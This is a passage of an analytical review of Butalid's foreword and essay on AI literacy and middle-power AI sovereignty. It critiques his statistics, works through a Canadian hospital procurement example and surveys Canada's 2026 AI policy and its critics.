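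The institute's slogan, given in Purdue University's *The Montreal AI Ethics Institute*, is that civic competence is "the foundation of change". Butalid's account of consultations makes this doubtful. If the gap between the public and the industry is structural, as he writes, a tenant can fully understand a policy and still lose to a full-time lobbyist. Literacy helps people use a chance to influence policy, but someone with power has to give them that chance or be forced to.

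He does name some ways to provide it: municipal experiments in AI governance, data cooperatives (whose members decide together how others may use their data) and frameworks that give Indigenous peoples control over data about them. He writes that these models work but gives no results and names no cases. This is the least developed part of the foreword, though a sympathetic official would need it most.

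The two statistics in the foreword also support his argument less than he suggests. He cites an MIT report for the claim that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots are failing, and that the cause is poor learning and integration rather than bad technology. He doesn't explain what counts as failing. A company that pilots ten tools and keeps one has a 90% failure rate without necessarily having done anything wrong. Even if the figure is right, it describes companies struggling to use a product, which is only loosely analogous to governments excluding the public.

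Butalid cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI literacy, and he calls people's inability to take part a "democratic deficit". But he doesn't say how the study measured literacy, and a test of knowledge could produce a very different ranking from a survey in which people rate themselves. Neither would necessarily measure what he means by literacy, because a country could do well on both while few of its citizens knew how to respond to a consultation.

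### The sovereignty essay

Butalid begins the essay with the competing AI action plans that the United States and China released within days of each other in July 2025. He asks what sovereignty means for middle powers such as Canada, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, which can't match either country's resources. He rejects total self-sufficiency and defines the aim as a practical capacity to govern AI at home, using five levers:

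- data, meaning ownership and control of the information that trains and runs AI systems, and a say in where companies store it
- compute, meaning access to AI chips and the data centres that house them
- models and standards, meaning the ability to build models, adapt them to local needs and set the rules they must meet
- talent, meaning the ability to train skilled people and keep them
- procurement, meaning the use of large government and business contracts to influence how suppliers behave

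Canada has strong research institutes, including Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. But its hospitals, banks and federal offices depend on foreign platforms, mostly American, and storing the data in Canada doesn't change who runs the software.

The government had started to respond by the time he wrote. Its 2024 budget provided $2 billion over five years for computing: $1 billion for public supercomputers, up to $700 million for commercial data centres and $300 million to help smaller companies get access. In November 2024 it launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which tests AI systems. The government's proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025. Butalid concluded that Canada was learning to evaluate foreign systems but still couldn't dictate terms to the companies behind them, and that for now it would have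 to rely on procurement and sector-specific rules.

He describes three strategies, which countries often combine. Under selective sovereignty, a country insists on local control and audits in critical areas, such as health data and elections, and accepts dependence elsewhere. Under coalition sovereignty, countries pool resources, as the Nordic countries do with supercomputers, so that their small markets become a single market that a supplier wants to keep. Under tactical alignment, a country adopts a larger set of rules, such as the EU's AI Act, and tries to shape it from within.

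Tactical alignment suits Canada least. Canada can copy EU rules but, unlike an EU member, has no vote on them. Butalid more or less accepts this when he writes that alignment from outside a bloc lowers compliance costs but reduces flexibility. Selective sovereignty is more practical, though it is hard to know which areas are critical. For example, a hospital's scheduling software may not look critical until it fails and the hospital has to cancel operations.

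Whichever strategy a country chooses, he recommends three priorities. The first is computing capacity that firms can book under transparent rules, with some of it set aside for testing AI in the public interest. The second is "interoperable assurance", meaning that countries accept one another's safety evaluations and incident reports, so that companies don't have to repeat the process in each country. The third is public contracts that require suppliers to disclose incidents, undergo independent evaluations and include provenance features, which help people trace where data or content came from.

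Butalid's working definition is that a country has AI sovereignty if it can set conditions for the AI systems it uses, check that suppliers meet them, and leave suppliers that don't. This is a good definition because it can be applied to a single purchase.

### How a hospital could use the definition

Suppose a Canadian hospital wants to buy a foreign AI system that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the front of the queue. The hospital's contract requires that the system miss no more than 5% of urgent cases, that the supplier report faults within two days, and that patients' scans stay in Canada.

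The supplier may refuse, because one hospital is a small customer and a large company can offer it the standard contract or nothing. The condition about scans may also protect patients less than it seems, because a foreign court might order the company to hand over data it stores in Canada.

If the supplier agrees, the hospital has to check that the system meets the conditions. It runs the system on old scans that doctors have already diagnosed, including 100 urgent ones, and the system misses seven of the urgent ones. That is over the limit, but a system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss seven or more about one time in four by chance. The supplier could reasonably say that the hospital had been unlucky. If ten hospitals pooled their scans and the system missed 70 of 1,000 urgent cases, the probability of a 5% system doing that badly by chance would be well under 1%.

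This is a better argument for shared testing than Butalid's, which is mainly that it makes compliance portable. A small buyer may be unable to verify its conditions alone, however carefully it writes them. Even the pooled result would apply only to the version the hospitals tested, and the supplier might update the software a month later.

Butalid writes that sovereignty requires "exit readiness, not just formal rights". Suppose a hospital wants to leave its AI supplier. The contract allows it, but staff have organised their shifts around the system, other software depends on its output, and a replacement would take a year to install. For the hospital, exit readiness would mean keeping its records in a format that other systems can read, practising work without the AI and knowing which supplier it would use next.

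A hospital might choose a model that it can download and run on its own computers. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that middle powers that rely on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama may still be dependent. The hospital could keep using its copy if the developer cut it off, but would probably need the same developer, or another foreign one, for a better version.

Exit readiness costs money every year and the hospital may never need it, so it is easy to cut from a budget. But without it the other two steps are much less effective, since a supplier has little reason to fix a fault for a customer that can't leave.

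### The comparison with Microsoft

To show how weak Canada's position is, Butalid compares Microsoft's market value, $3.85 trillion in November 2025, with Canada's GDP of $2.24 trillion in 2024. This is a bad comparison because market value is what it would cost to buy all of the company's shares, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year.

He also refers to firms whose annual revenues "rival or exceed the GDP of middle powers". Both are yearly amounts, but the claim is wrong for Canada. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $280 billion, roughly an eighth of Canada's GDP. The claim could be true of a very large company and a small economy such as Singapore's. Even then, revenue includes money the company pays its suppliers, while GDP avoids this double counting.

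His point holds without either comparison, because bargaining power depends on who would lose more if the deal ended. Losing every hospital in Canada would barely affect Microsoft. The hospitals would have to replace software they use all day, so even a company a hundredth of Microsoft's size could have the same bargaining power over them.

Butalid thinks middle powers need to help "domestic champions" grow as well as govern their foreign suppliers. A Canadian supplier would answer to Canadian courts, and a foreign government would find it harder to cut off the service. But domestic suppliers are still awkward for the essay, because a hospital might find it just as hard to leave a Canadian company, and a government that had spent money building up that company might be reluctant to punish it for breaking the government's conditions.

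### Canadian policy in 2026 and the critics

Canada's government moved closer to Butalid's position in the first half of 2026. In a speech at Davos on 20 January, Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that collective investment was cheaper than "everyone building their own fortress". This is close to the argument for coalition sovereignty. In *Sovereignty Is Not Solitude*, Yunusov connects the speech to her proposal that Canada should master open-source AI instead of trying to build everything itself.

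On 4 June, according to Orange Wang in the South China Morning Post, Canada adopted "building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation" as one of its aims. Its national strategy, AI for All, would also expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which Canada, Germany and other countries plan to share research, standards and infrastructure. CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* welcomes the alliance but says the strategy doesn't properly explain how the alliance would work. Butalid's essay arguably has the same weakness, since it recommends coalitions without discussing who would pay for a shared supercomputer or get to use it first.

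Companies were adding computing capacity too. Ivey Business School reported in May 2026 that Telus had sold all the capacity of its AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, and announced three more. Bell expected to have more than 300 megawatts of such capacity in Canada by the end of 2027. One speaker thought Canada would have no real choice of chips for the next five years, so these centres give it control of the buildings and electricity but not of the most important equipment. The sold-out centre helps explain why Butalid wants reserved capacity, since a university team testing a medical system could otherwise wait a long time behind paying customers.

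An article in Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, criticizes this sort of spending more sharply. It describes an expensive computing cluster that few people use, with no connection to public services or Canadian firms, as only "a technology showcase". Its test of success is whether a hospital or tax agency can keep working through a cyberattack, an export ban or a sudden rise in foreign prices. This test is very close to Butalid's idea of exit readiness, but easier to apply. His list of five levers, by contrast, could encourage a government to buy a little of everything and claim that it has achieved sovereignty.

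The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives objects that Canada promotes itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative without a functioning AI law. Procurement policy can't fill that gap, because the conditions a public hospital puts in its contracts don't protect a tenant whose landlord buys bad screening software. Butalid presents procurement and sectoral rules as what Canada had left after its AI bill died, but they are at best a partial replacement.

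Brookings, an American think tank, has more faith in procurement. It wants middle powers to make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy AI, which would give their companies early customers and steady revenue. Several countries buying together would have more influence than one hospital. But a commitment to buy from partners weakens the threat to leave, and strict conditions could favour large foreign suppliers that can easily afford the tests. Butalid argues that high standards reward the firms that meet them, but he doesn't show that those firms would be Canadian.

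A Chinese academic quoted by Wang takes the most pessimistic view, that European technological sovereignty may be an "illusion" while the United States and China dominate AI. The academic also urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. If suppliers are trying to become indispensable, middle powers will find it harder every year to leave them.

Butalid's essay answers part of this. He never promises independence, and Chatham House agrees that complete independence is out of reach for middle powers. They can still choose where to specialise, cooperate and depend on others. The harder problem is that a country leaving an American system may have to switch to a Chinese one or accept something worse. Butalid doesn't discuss how much worse a system a country should tolerate. Accepting a worse system may be worthwhile in a few critical areas, which is probably the best argument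 for selective sovereignty, but doing so across a whole economy would be very expensive.

### His statement of November 2026

When the institute released Volume 8, Butalid said in a statement AIhub published on 23 November 2026 that AI was entering the services people depend on through decisions they had "little opportunity to influence". He asked whether safeguards work in practice, whether institutions answer for their failures and whether the people affected have "meaningful authority to challenge those decisions".

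The last phrase goes further than the foreword. In 2025 he wanted people to know how to make their voices heard, but an official can hear a complaint and ignore it. Authority implies that the official has to act. It also fills a gap in his definition of sovereignty. A hospital can drop a supplier, but a patient whose X-ray the system wrongly put at the back of the queue usually can't choose another system, so she needs a way to make the hospital look again.

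He didn't specify what that authority should be. It could be a right to an explanation, an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, or a power to stop the hospital using the system at all. These would place very different burdens on hospitals, which would resist the last much more than the first. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had raised the question before his statement, asking in *The AI Ethics Brief #193* in June 2026 who can contest authority over AI and "who can say no?"

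### Articles, talks and AI safety

Butalid's other public work is less well documented. On 26 May 2025 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published his article on Canada's first minister of AI, with recommendations for the new office. Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, has a contributor page for him that lists no articles. The institute's *Press* page lists five pieces published on that site in 2023 and 2024, but without authors. All five appeared while Gupta was alive, and none can safely be credited to Butalid.

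He was also a speaker at the Point Zero Forum, probably in 2025, judging by the number of newsletter subscribers given in his biography there. His page lists a roundtable on the EU AI Act but doesn't say whether he led it or took part. In their description, the organisers praise the Act's risk-based approach but worry that compliance costs could hurt start-ups and drive talent out of Europe, which isn't necessarily his opinion. In the sovereignty essay, he instead stresses that countries outside the EU can lower their companies' costs by following EU rules.

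He mentions in the foreword that people at panel discussions kept asking him how to start using AI in their organisations and how to think about ethics in practice. This may be why he prefers contracts and tests to general principles.

He writes little about AI safety in the foreword and the essay. He asks whether countries like Canada can keep their own standards when the superpowers put technological dominance ahead of safety, and he supports independent evaluations and cooperation between national safety institutes. He does not discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, or how developers might prevent it. The testing capacity he wants would help researchers study those dangers as well as check a hospital's X-ray software, but he argues for it on the grounds of public services, trade and bargaining power. Other people wrote Volume 7's chapter on safety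 and alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), so it should not be read as his view.
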